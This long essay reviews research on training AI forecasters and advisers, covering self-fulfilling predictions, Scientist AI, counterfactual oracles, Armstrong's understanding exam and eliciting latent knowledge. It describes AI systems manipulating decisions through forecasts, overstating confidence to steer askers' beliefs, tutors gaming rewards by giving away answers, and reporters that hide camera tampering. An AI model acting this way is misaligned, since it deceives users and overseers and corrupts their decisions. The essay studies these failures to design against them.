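Hudson tested the method in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training calculation included the effect of each forecast on the decision, so a model could learn to manipulate the choice. With ordinary scoring, models became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the quality of the decisions kept rising.

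The main weakness is the assumption that all forecasters have the same knowledge. Hudson replies that this is less worrying when both forecasts come from one model, and that competition still worked when random changes inside the network made the two forecasts differ. But two copies of one model will tie if they always give the same dishonest forecast. The experiments avoid this by holding one copy's forecast fixed while adjusting the other's, so training rewards the second copy for correcting the first.

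Decision makers have to list their options instead of simply asking what will happen, and if the list is vague, the forecast can still influence the outcome. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecast of a disappointing lunch may lead her to order a cheaper meal, which may then disappoint. Listing every dish at every restaurant prevents this. Hudson shows that repeatedly dividing the options in half keeps the work manageable, so a list of 1,000 takes about ten comparisons.

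### Training on a fixed record

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues separate making predictions from deciding how to use them. A neural network called the Predictor estimates probabilities, and a separate program called the Scaffold determines what to release. In an April 2026 interview with Bengio, Robert Wiblin compared such a system to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. The comparison is a little generous because many of the Predictor's answers, unlike a weather forecast, could change what they describe.

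The Predictor's dataset stays fixed throughout training. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining broad starting assumptions about the world with the dataset. The dataset labels claims separately from facts. Lu and Bengio (2026) explain in *AI Safety* that a company's announcement that its product is safe counts as evidence that the company said so, and the Predictor still has to judge whether the product is safe. This labeling should also make the Predictor less likely to adopt the goals expressed in the human writing it learns from.

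Training must also be consequence-invariant, as the previous section explained. Bengio and colleagues express this requirement formally as a symmetry. If we swap two futures that the starting assumptions treat as interchangeable throughout the Predictor's answers, training must treat the swapped Predictor exactly as it treats the original. A reward for bringing about one of the two futures would break this symmetry, because it would favor one version of the Predictor over the other.

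Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right each turn. If the published chance of a move to the right is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true chance, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor could then steer the marker toward position +5 without making a false forecast, by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it was to the right.

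Left and right are interchangeable here, so a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat them as mirror images. If it gives 75% at position +3, it must give 25% at −3 and 50% at 0. It therefore can't drive the marker to +5 from every starting point, but it could still drive it to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyze for realistic cases. They require the training process to be symmetric, but not every Predictor it produces, because an imperfect Predictor will make lopsided errors.

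The Predictor still has to predict the effects of its answers, so its training includes questions such as "How likely is a bank run if the system releases a forecast of 70%?" These questions treat the release as an intervention, as though someone outside the system had set the number. The number may change what depositors do next, but it isn't evidence about the bank's condition beforehand. The Predictor learns to estimate the consequences of a release correctly, but training doesn't use those consequences to adjust the choice of what to release.

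Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, it would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 1.2%. Lu and Bengio describe using the same check on other AI systems. If an agent proposes installing a software patch, the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt a service or create a new weakness, and a program compares the estimates with fixed limits.

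Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit in spite of this check. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces one:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor})\le C\times R$$

If the randomly initialized Predictors are sorted into groups with similar training losses, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

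The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the Predictor must miss 100 warning signs for each user. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and say their theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single network's errors often have a common cause. A Predictor that consistently underestimated slow manipulation might make all 10,000 errors, and the relevant share would then be the share of Predictors with that one flaw.

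The theorem assumes a limit on $C$. Bengio and colleagues argue that $C$ should be small because no training signal points toward dangerous Predictors, but they have not proved it. Nobody can calculate $C$ or $R$ directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a group would refute a claim that $R$ is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Even a perfect Predictor must also be safe over a whole deployment, since the small risks from many answers could add up to a large one.

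The guarantee covers only harmful goals that arise within the Predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, hostile questions, agents built on top of the Predictor, deployments in which several Predictors interact, and mistakes caused by too little data or computation. They also assume that nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to produce a harmful result. They only partly address how to get a model to report everything it has learned.

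When several forecasts would each come true if released, the Scaffold's audited rules must still determine which one to release, for example by preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. The choice still influences the outcome, but that influence is visible. If no forecast would come true, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

Heitzig would rather remove this choice by having the system report a range. Suppose investors will read a forecast of a startup's chance of success, and publishing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that the actual chance. Without a forecast, the chance is 40%. Starting with a forecast of 40% and repeatedly replacing it with the probability it would produce leads to 10%, so the proposed answer is 10% to 40%. Under suitable assumptions about how people react to a range, the resulting probability will fall inside it whichever part they adopt.

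The result depends on what people would have done without a forecast, and it leaves out the two optimistic possibilities. Heitzig also gives a rule that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, which for this startup would produce a range of 10% to 90%. That range is fairer to the different possible futures but gives the founder very little information. Designers also have to choose between the two rules.

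Developers lose an obvious way to improve the system because they may not select versions by their results in use. They may add later events to a larger dataset and train a new Predictor on it, but the old one cannot learn from its own results. Bengio and colleagues also don't start from an existing language model, so a full-scale system would have to be trained from scratch. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, that would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero, Bengio's research organization, had raised about $35 million in donations. The paper sets out requirements for labeling the data but no finished method.

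### Asking only safe questions

The simplest design leaves the AI and its scoring rule unchanged and asks only questions whose outcome the answer can't change, such as those about mathematics or settled facts about the past. Some forecasts come close. Boeken and colleagues cite epidemiologists who forecast Covid-19 only a short time ahead, because new public health measures would take longer than that to affect the numbers.

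Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a looser test of whether a question with a list of possible answers is safe to ask. The AI's answer may affect events as long as it doesn't change which answer is best. A published election forecast might shift the margin by a point without changing the winner, so it would be safe to ask who will win but not by how much. The test requires some idea of how people will react, which may be as hard to predict as the election.

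Even an oracle that answers only mathematical questions can have an incentive to influence people if trainers add up its scores across questions. According to Rubi and Johannes, an AI that maximizes its total accuracy does best when people ask many easy questions quickly. An AI that minimizes its total error does best when people stop asking. In both cases, it could gain by giving answers that change what people ask next, even though its answers can't change the mathematical facts. Scoring each question separately removes this reward.

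The harder problem is that the right reward in training doesn't guarantee the right behavior afterward. Rubi and Johannes compare two predictors trained on historical records. One reports its estimate without considering the report's effect. The other takes that effect into account and chooses the report with the highest expected score. Historical events can't respond to new forecasts, so the reports have no effect and the two predictors give identical answers. Both fit the training data perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

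A predictor that counts the effect of its own forecasts and one that doesn't can both fit the historical data, but their answers differ once people start acting on them. In the first example of the previous section, the predictor that counts its effect would announce 80% where the honest forecast is 60%. The historical data is also consistent with a predictor that looks for later chances to make its old forecasts come true. Limiting the questions helps only as long as people respect the limit, and they will be tempted to ask other questions once a model has been reliable on the safe ones.

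Rubi and Johannes think there is some reason to expect the harmless version. Both versions have to estimate the probabilities, but the harmful one also calculates which report would score best. That extra calculation brings no extra reward in training, so learning may favor the simpler predictor. They add that nobody knows how to guarantee this result. A second experiment in *Joint Scoring Rules* started with models that had already learned to manipulate decisions and retrained some of them in a setting where forecasts had no effect. Those models became less manipulative, but the decline was slower and smaller than in models trained to compete against a slightly different version of themselves.

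This objection also applies to Scientist AI, which learns from a fixed record. The questions about released forecasts partly answer it. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which a forecast changes the outcome and adding the results to the dataset, which would give the Predictor evidence about its own effects. Whether it would generalize from these to much larger effects is an empirical question. The counterfactual oracle has an advantage here that partly makes up for its drawback. Its 100 scored answers come from the same live questions that people ask, and when it answers, it can't tell which questions will end in an erasure. A predictor that exaggerated to influence readers would therefore lose points on the scored answers.

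### When the answer is supposed to change the outcome

People often ask for a forecast because they hope to prevent what it describes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of medical risk predictions, which doctors use to prevent illness. Heitzig argues more generally that people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answers. A design that prevented all influence would therefore also remove the benefit of asking.

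Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of a heart attack without treatment and a 10% chance with it, and will accept treatment if the forecast is at least 20%. No single forecast is accurate, because a forecast of 20% or more leads to treatment and a true risk of 10%, while a lower one leaves the risk at 30%.

A rule against questions whose answers affect the outcome would forbid the patient from asking. A counterfactual oracle would report 30%, which is a useful warning even though giving it makes the number wrong. A Scaffold that released the number closest to the risk resulting from its release would report 20%, which is the risk neither with treatment nor without it. Competing forecasters would report both 30% and 10%, and so could the Scientist AI Predictor if asked about each choice.

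The two numbers together are the most useful answer, but they help only if the patient understands them and acts. A good design would give the AI no extra reward for the patient's decision, while leaving the patient free to be persuaded by the facts. All four designs focus on removing the extra reward. None of them would lower the score of an accurate answer if the patient misread it as saying that the treatment itself carries a 30% risk.

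## Rewarding the asker's accuracy: proposals and failures

A belief-graded objective would lower the AI's score if the heart patient misread the answer. Under the quadratic rule, a patient who mistook the 10% risk with treatment for 30% would lower the AI's expected score by 0.04. The AI could recover that loss by explaining the two numbers better.

Stuart Armstrong thought it was fairly easy to get the truth out of an AI oracle and much harder to get a human to understand it. In *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017), he gives examples of true answers that would help nobody. An AI might correctly report that a strategy will make cancer rarer, but leave out that it does so by killing everyone. Or it might report a relationship between protein ratios and electronegativity that even an expert could hardly use.

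### Accurate beliefs, unchanged values

In 2015, Armstrong proposed having an AI improve the asker's beliefs without changing the asker's values. The proposal is attractive because nobody has to define an accurate answer, as he explained under *Oracle AI*. The condition on values is meant to rule out answers that work by making the asker want something else.

The post also suspects that this distinction will be hard to draw because it would be useful. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes research in which students' preferences about their education rested partly on mistaken folk theories, and correcting those theories changed the preferences. A rule that froze every preference would forbid the correction, while one that froze only people's deepest values would allow it but require someone to decide which preferences are deep.

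Readers also questioned whether human values are stable enough to hold fixed. Armstrong replied that human values have only ever occupied a tiny part of the space of possible values, so they are practically static compared with the changes an AI might cause. That may be enough to identify an AI that gives people inhuman values, but not one that moves a voter from one ordinary party to another, because both sets of values are well within the human range.

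### From messenger to exam

Armstrong's later designs test what the asker can do, so nobody has to separate beliefs from values. In one, a tutor AI has to get certain facts to a second AI but can send them only through a human. Both AIs earn a reward if the facts arrive. The hope is that the facts will arrive intact only if the human has understood them.

But a messenger doesn't have to understand the message. The tutor could teach the human a meaningless code, and the second AI could extract the code and work out the facts. Armstrong therefore barred the second AI from learning anything from the human. It only puts a question into words, like an invigilator explaining an exam sheet, and the human's "yes" or "no" counts as the answer. The resulting exam works as follows:

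1. The tutor and the invigilator start with the same probabilities, $P$, about some subject.
2. The designers select a vast set of $N$ yes-or-no questions, each close to 50-50 under $P$. They include the negation of every question, so exactly half of the correct answers are "yes."
3. The tutor alone receives new evidence, updates its probabilities to $P'$ and explains them to the human. It doesn't know which question will come up.
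4. A random draw picks one question. The invigilator still knows only $P$ and never hears from the human. It translates the technical question into terms the human can follow.
5. The human answers, and both AIs earn a reward if the answer is correct.

Each restriction prevents a form of cheating. If 99% of the answers were "no," the tutor could tell the human to say "no" every time. If the invigilator knew $P'$, it could hint at the answer. Memorization helps little because the set is so large. If the tutor taught the human 1,000 unrelated answers out of a billion, the chance of a correct answer would rise only from 50% to 50.00005%. To do better, the tutor has to teach something that answers many questions at once.

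Holding an exam after every conversation would be tedious, so Armstrong suggested a surprise exam with a small probability $\varepsilon$, perhaps one time in a thousand. The rest of the time, people use what they have learned. His counterfactual oracle is also rewarded only on rare, random occasions, but an exam can only score explanations that someone has heard, so the exam scheme lacks that design's protection against influence.

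### Passing without understanding

A commenter on *True understanding comes from passing exams* proposed a way to cheat. The tutor compresses the facts into a short string and has the human memorize it with a memory palace, a technique that links each item to an object in an imagined building. Armstrong replied that the invigilator gets no information from the human, so it could not read the string. The commenter answered that the invigilator wouldn't need to read it, because it could translate a question about proteins into one about whether the third object in the palace has a warm color.

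Armstrong conceded that this could work if the human was able and willing to do it. He thought the trick was brittle, because both AIs must know the exact sequence of objects, and designers might break it by making each AI less certain about the other. He said it was a big unknown whether memorized data would beat something close to understanding on a billion questions. Another commenter compared the method to a compressed lookup table, which involves no understanding. Armstrong replied that a human mind would have to run the table, and that understanding helps people do that.

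The choice of questions may be a more serious problem. One reader pointed out that most differences between $P$ and $P'$ could be trivial to a human, so someone might pass without knowing the one that matters. Armstrong agreed and said he was still thinking about it. The requirement that each question be close to 50-50 could make this worse. In the cancer example, the question that matters is whether people survive the treatment, but the exam would exclude it if $P$ makes survival almost certain.

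In 2020 Nandi Schoots applied the idea to debate, a method in which two AIs argue for rival proposals before a human judge. A debater gains by being convincing, so it may leave out useful facts. For example, an AI arguing for a holiday in Bali might not mention that the traveler needs to get a passport quickly. Schoots suggested having one AI propose options and another, an "epistemic helper," help the human think about them.

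Rewarding the helper for seeming insightful would encourage it to make people feel they had been helped. Schoots therefore suggested testing whether people become better at predicting events or solving problems, and cited Armstrong's exam as a related idea. A commenter objected that the helper would then have an incentive to manipulate which predictions people make and how they turn out. Schoots replied that making the world more predictable may be much harder for a limited AI than making a person better at prediction, so the design might be safe in the short term. This defense weakens as the AI becomes more capable.

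### An asker who moves halfway

Scoring an AI by what the asker comes to believe can reward a false answer, even when the asker is well-meaning and the question is ordinary. Suppose the AI's probability for an event is 70%, and the asker starts at 50% and moves only halfway to whatever number the AI states. Stating 90% would bring the asker to 70%, which gives the AI a better expected score than truthfully stating 70% and leaving the asker at 60%.

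| AI's answer | Asker's belief afterward | World-graded score | Belief-graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −0.2500 | −0.2500 |
| 70% | 60% | **−0.2100** | −0.2200 |
| 80% | 65% | −0.2200 | −0.2125 |
| 90% | 70% | −0.2500 | **−0.2100** |
| 100% | 75% | −0.3000 | −0.2125 |

The world-graded AI answers 70% and leaves the asker at 60%, while the belief-graded AI answers 90% and brings the asker to 70%. If the AI's 70% estimate already accounts for everything the asker knows, the false answer leaves the asker better informed.

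*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates grading by the facts with a football referee who is rewarded for every call that a perfect video review confirms. If the referee trusts the linesmen, the best strategy is to follow them. If the reward depended instead on what the crowd came to believe, a referee facing a skeptical crowd might do better by overstating the case.

More generally, if the asker starts at $b_0$ and moves a fraction $w$ of the way to the answer, a belief-graded AI with probability $q$ does best by saying

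$$r^*=b_0+\frac{q-b_0}{w}$$

as long as the result is between 0 and 1. The best answer therefore depends on who is asking. With $q$ at 70% and $w$ at one-half, an asker who starts at 50% hears 90%, one who starts at 70% hears 70%, and one who starts at 90% hears 50%. All three end up at 70%, but they may be puzzled if they compare notes.

The required answer can also exceed 100%. If an asker starts at 50% and moves halfway toward the AI's answer, any $q$ above 75% calls for an answer above 100%. The AI can say at most 100%, so it gives the same answer for an event it considers 76% likely as for one it considers 99% likely, and no reader can tell the two apart.

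Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found something similar with real people in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). Participants judged paintings, city photographs, online comments and census records, then saw advice and could revise their answers. They were told the advice came from an AI, but it was the average answer of earlier participants. People changed their answers only about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to choose how much to inflate the advice's stated confidence. In follow-up tests with participants in Britain, covering two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the inflated confidence than with the original.

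The inflation helped in a favorable setting. The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, compared with 64% to 73% for unaided participants, so most people gained by listening to it more. Participants also got no feedback on individual questions, which would have made the inflation hard to notice. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the method can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use. They did not study how people adapt to it over time.

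### When the asker learns the pattern

Suppose the asker keeps records and notices that events the AI calls 90% likely happen 70% of the time. The asker should then read "90%" as 70%, and already does so by moving only halfway from 50% to the AI's number. This habit began as distrust, but it now correctly adjusts for the AI's exaggeration. Neither side can gain by changing alone, because if the AI honestly said 70%, the asker would believe 60%, and if the asker fully trusted the AI's 90%, the asker would believe 90%.

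This arrangement works only for people who know about it. A newcomer who takes the answer literally will believe 90%. Suppose the AI has to give one answer to an audience in which half the people trust it fully and half move only halfway from 50% to whatever it says. The answer that scores best when graded by their beliefs is 74%, which leaves the first group at 74% and the second at 62%. An asker who learns to read "90%" as 70% but still distrusts the AI may move only halfway from 50% to 70%, and the AI would have to say 130% to bring that person to 70%.

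Honest answers can also become a stable convention. An asker who sees that events the AI calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time has good reason to start trusting the number fully. Honest answers can express every probability, and they work for strangers too. But people who distrust the AI remain less accurate until they have seen enough of its record.

An AI can also correct for distrust without misstating anything. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan, 2025) tested AI assistants that gave supporting explanations when users' trust was low and counterarguments when it was high. Among laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, these adjustments reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. An objective that grades the asker's beliefs would reward such explanations, but it would equally reward an exaggeration that had the same effect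 on those beliefs.

### Is it deception?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of lying as making an untruthful statement to another person with the intention that they believe it. The 90% answer is untruthful, but the AI scores best if the asker doesn't believe it and settles on 70%. So even if we treat the AI's objective as an intention, the answer isn't a lie in the traditional sense.

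In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the economist Joel Sobel reaches a different result by separating lying from deception. He calls a statement a lie if the speaker believes its accepted meaning is false, whatever effect it has. He calls it deceptive if another available message would have left the listener with beliefs closer to the truth. By these definitions, the 90% answer is a lie but not a deception. Sobel compares such cases to a seller's inflated claims, which fool nobody if every buyer discounts them.

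Sobel's definition assumes a speaker who knows the truth, but the AI has only a probability. If the AI's 70% stands in for the truth, the definition counts the honest answer as deceptive, because it leaves the asker at 60% when another answer would have brought them to 70%. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* avoids this by comparing the listener's beliefs before and after the message. Its first attempt at a definition counts a signal as deceptive if it lowers the logarithm of the probability that the listener assigns to the true state. This is the belief-graded objective under the logarithmic rule with the sign reversed. By that test, neither an answer of 70% nor one of 90% is deceptive on average, since both improve on the asker's original 50%.

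All of these calculations cover only the asker's belief about the event. An asker who takes the answer as a sincere report of the AI's confidence also wrongly comes to believe that the AI is 90% sure. That mistake doesn't affect the score, although it could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to rely on the AI again.

### Six ways to raise the score

Informing the asker is only one way to raise a belief-graded score, and a world-graded objective rewards some of the others too.

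| Method | Example | Does world-graded scoring also reward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | State 70% and explain the evidence | Yes for the number, no for the explanation |
| Misstate to offset a bias | Say 90% to someone who moves halfway | No |
| Teach to the test | Supply the exam answer without the reasoning | No, because nobody tests the asker |
| Steer toward easy questions | Encourage questions that people can already answer | Yes, if the AI gains from its total score across questions |
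| Change the asker | Persuade the asker to copy the AI | Only if the asker's later questions or actions affect the score |
| Change the world | Make an expected event more likely | Yes, if the answer can affect the outcome |

Rewarding an AI tutor for its student's success can create a strong incentive to teach to the test. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a language model to tutor a simulated student in mathematics. They rewarded the tutor when the student could solve the problem the two had just discussed, with the conversation still in view. The student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. Heavily penalizing the tutor for giving away solutions reduced that share to 5.4%, but also the student's gain to 21.2 points.

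In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), Macina, Kapur and Sachan used a test much closer to Armstrong's exam. The simulated student had to solve a new variant of the problem and could see only its own side of the conversation, so giving away the solution no longer raised the reward. A small tutor trained this way still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. When added checks penalized errors and giving away the solution, the figure was 31%, but the student improved by about the same amount. Macina and colleagues explain that training does not remove a behavior that doesn't lower the reward, although they ran each version only once.

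Their recipe also caused tutors to stop assigning independent work. Such work helps students over many problems, but the benefit doesn't appear before a test at the end of one conversation. Even a well-designed test rewards only the learning that has appeared by the time students take it.

Changing the asker can be benign. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) proposes adjusting people's confidence in their own judgment so that they rely on AI advice neither too much nor too little. But an adviser that is usually right, and is graded on what people come to believe, can score highest by getting them to stop judging for themselves. In the experiments of Vodrahalli and colleagues, participants identified the period of a painting correctly 63.7% of the time alone and 75.5% of the time after seeing the advice. The advice was right 90.1%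 of the time, so copying it would have raised their accuracy by almost 15 more percentage points, but they would have lost any chance of catching its mistakes.

Like world-grading, belief-grading therefore gives the AI an incentive to steer questions and outcomes. It also lets the AI gain by influencing anything that affects the tested belief, including the asker's trust, memory and self-confidence, even when the asker's actions cannot affect the outcome.

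### What a fixed answer key still prevents

The best reply is that the AI still can't gain by leaving the asker with a belief it expects the answer key to contradict. By contrast, the persuader in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) earns a reward for each increase in the listener's belief, and over a conversation these rewards add up to half the total change. That part of the reward doesn't depend on an answer key, so the persuader gains by raising the belief whether or not the claim is true.

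In the halfway example, a belief-graded AI gains by moving the asker from 60% to 70% but loses 0.04 by pushing on to 90%. If the answer key consists of settled facts, the AI also can't improve its score by changing the outcome. Its score still depends on what the asker believes, but on each tested question it is rewarded for the asker being right.

This protection covers only the questions on the exam. Trainers could extend it by asking people how likely the AI considers the event, so that an AI that said 90% without believing it would lose points if the asker took the number as its real view. But to mark that question, trainers would need to know the AI's own probability. As *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out, developers usually have no precise access to what an AI believes.

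## Grading truth and understanding separately

Trainers could try to combine the two objectives by grading an answer's truth against the facts and its usefulness in some other way. They would need the separate grade for usefulness because, for most questions, an AI can't give a useful answer without taking the asker into account.

### Choosing among true statements

Almost any question has countless true answers. If someone asks what a new cancer strategy will do, an AI could truthfully describe its cost or its effect on hospital parking. Even if only 20 facts are worth mentioning and the answer has room for three, the AI has 1,140 combinations to choose from. To choose well, it has to judge which facts are relevant to what the asker is trying to do and estimate what the asker already knows.

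Reporting only that Armstrong's lethal strategy ends cancer is misleading because any listener assumes the patients survive. In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, Armstrong suggests how this could happen by accident. Trainers may have a good formal definition of "humans have cancer" but none of "humans are still alive." They could then learn that a strategy will end cancer but not whether anyone will survive it.

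One reply is that an AI has nothing to select when it answers a well-defined question with only a probability. If someone asks whether a particular bank will close by December 31, the scoring rule determines the best number, no matter who asks. The forecaster in *Future-as-Label* learned to give such numbers without any readers taking part in its training.

This works only if the asker has already decided what is relevant. People who take the patients' survival for granted won't think to ask about it. They could request probabilities for 1,000 possible side effects, but they would then have to decide which ones to read. The reply also doesn't cover explanations. If the heart patient asks why treatment lowers the risk from 30% to 10%, any short answer leaves out most of the causes.

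A similar problem arises in philosophy of language from Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers should be both truthful and relevant. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, treat these as two kinds of benefit to the listener. Truthfulness has epistemic utility because it improves the listener's beliefs, and relevance has decision-theoretic utility because it improves the listener's actions. A speaker who cares about both might say that a train leaves at nine when it leaves at 9:02, because the small error won't make anyone miss it.

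Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* that the two are hard to tell apart in standard communication experiments. For their 2023 experiments, Sumers and colleagues designed a game in which a statement could be true but useless, or false but useful. Participants tried to be both truthful and useful. When these aims conflicted, they made graded trade-offs between them instead of always putting the same one first.

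An AI trained to make the same trade between truth and relevance would sometimes earn the most reward by stating a useful falsehood, and its reward would depend on what the asker did next. Trainers can avoid rewarding falsehoods by requiring statements to be true and using relevance only to choose among them. They can use a model of the asker so that the reward doesn't depend on what the asker actually does.

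### Modelling the asker without a stake in the asker

An AI can predict how people will react to an answer without earning anything from their reaction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* relies on this distinction when it has a Predictor forecast the effects of its own answers. The same distinction applies to beliefs. Let $b(a)$ be the probability that the real asker holds after reading answer $a$, and $m(a)$ the probability that a fixed model of the asker gives. Trainers can then choose between two rewards:

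$$S(b(a),y) \qquad\text{or}\qquad S(m(a),y)$$

Both rewards take understanding into account, but only $S(b(a),y)$ depends on how a real person reacts. Trainers can test a reward for this dependence by varying the real asker's reaction while keeping the answer and the facts the same. If the reward changes, the AI has an incentive to influence that reaction.

Trainers can use a model of evaluators' mistakes to avoid rewarding an AI for misleading people. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss an early experiment in which trainers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed it had grasped the ball. If trainers know what the evaluators believed, they can credit the approval to grasping the ball instead of to placing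 the hand in front of it.

In Lang and Forré's model, a person values certain features of the AI's behavior. Let $R_i$ be the value of feature $i$, $\lambda_i$ the extent to which it is really present, and $\epsilon_i$ the extent to which the evaluator believes it is present. Then

$$\text{approval}=\sum_i \epsilon_i R_i \qquad\qquad \text{real value}=\sum_i \lambda_i R_i$$

If grasping is the only feature, a fooled evaluator believes the grasp happened ($\epsilon=1$) when it didn't ($\lambda=0$). An approval score of 1 then implies that grasping is worth 1, so a real grasp should earn 1 and the trick 0. The method can't always identify the values. For example, if an evaluator always believes that grasping and lifting happen together, it's impossible to tell from the scores which of them matters. The analysis is theoretical, and Lang and Forré make only a preliminary proposal for building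 such models of belief in practice.

### Three ways to separate the grades

One design scores the AI with a simulated reader, a model $m$ that stands in for the asker in training and turns an answer $a$ into a forecast. The reward $S(m(a),y)$ scores that forecast against the answer key $y$. If the simulated reader stays fixed, the AI gains nothing by making real people more trusting, more forgetful or easier to predict. The AI must also be unable to change the answer key, so if released answers can affect $y$, trainers still need protections such as erasure or a fixed record.

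The AI may still have a reason to misstate its forecast, because the more the simulated reader resembles a person, the more the AI can gain by exploiting human weaknesses. If the reader moves only halfway toward the AI's number, like the asker in the previous section, the AI again does best by saying 90% when it believes 70%. That would mislead a real asker who trusts it fully. Trainers could prevent this by making the reader take every number at face value. But a reader without human weaknesses never misreads an answer, so the AI wouldn't learn to prevent mistakes like the heart patient's.

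Updating the simulated reader can bring real people's reactions back into training. Suppose the AI exaggerates and people learn to discount its answers. A simulated reader updated to copy them will discount the answers too, and an AI trained with that reader will exaggerate more.

Another design uses a predictor, scored by $S(r,y)$ for its probability $r$, and a separately trained explainer that helps people understand that number. Trainers might reward the explainer with $-(b-r)^2$, where $b$ is the belief of a real or simulated reader. The explainer can't change $r$, and the explanation doesn't affect the predictor's score. Trainers can score the explainer without waiting for the outcome, since $r$ is available at once. But if events that the predictor calls 70% likely happen only half the time, a perfect explainer will leave the asker's belief 20 points too high.

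This design moves most of the remaining incentive to influence people into the explainer, which is rewarded for bringing someone to 70% by whatever arguments work. One advantage is that trainers can ask the predictor to check each claim in the explanation. The Explainer in Scientist AI has a narrower role. It suggests intermediate claims, such as the steps of a proof sketch, that help the Predictor reach a better probability, and its training doesn't measure whether people understand them.

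Finally, trainers could reward the asker's accuracy on the condition that the AI says only what it believes. If $q$ is the AI's own probability, $r$ the number it states and $e$ its explanation, the AI has to

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}\,S(b(r,e),y)\quad\text{subject to } r=q \text{ and the AI believing every claim in } e$$

With the asker who moves halfway, the AI must now say 70%, which leaves the asker at 60% and the AI 0.01 points short of its best score. The AI can recover some of that difference by earning more trust, but not by saying 90%. It could show its past forecasts, name its sources or give a calculation that the asker can check. If this persuades the asker to move three-quarters of the way, the asker's belief rises to 65% and the AI recovers three-quarters of the difference.

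Some distrust is reasonable. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, describe people as trusting speakers who are reliable and have their interests at heart, and ignoring those who are incompetent or self-interested. A good record shows reliability, but the asker also needs to know what the AI gains from the answer. Computing the AI's reward from outcomes instead of from its own estimate helps with this. If events that the AI calls 70% likely happen 60% of the time, an asker who lowers the number to 60% already has the best belief, and an AI that persuades such askers to believe 70% will lose points over many questions.

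### What the AI knows and what it reports

All three designs need an AI that reports what it has learned. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training might not produce one. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and traps. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences tamper with the camera, so the video still shows the diamond in place after a thief has taken it. To forecast that video, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The problem is getting the system to report what it knows about the tampering.

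Trainers could add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would reward correct answers in simple cases that people can check. This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts the predictor's own information into words. A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the actions. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. When tampering hides a theft from people, the translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

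Mistakes in the answer key favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases in a predictable way, a perfect translator matches 990 labels and a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a single wrong label can be enough to favor the simulator, because "tell the questioner what they think is true" then fits every example and "tell the truth" does not.

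*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalizes this in two theorems. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, unless something makes training favor an honest system over an equally capable dishonest one. Rewards based on behavior can't do this when the two systems behave identically in training.

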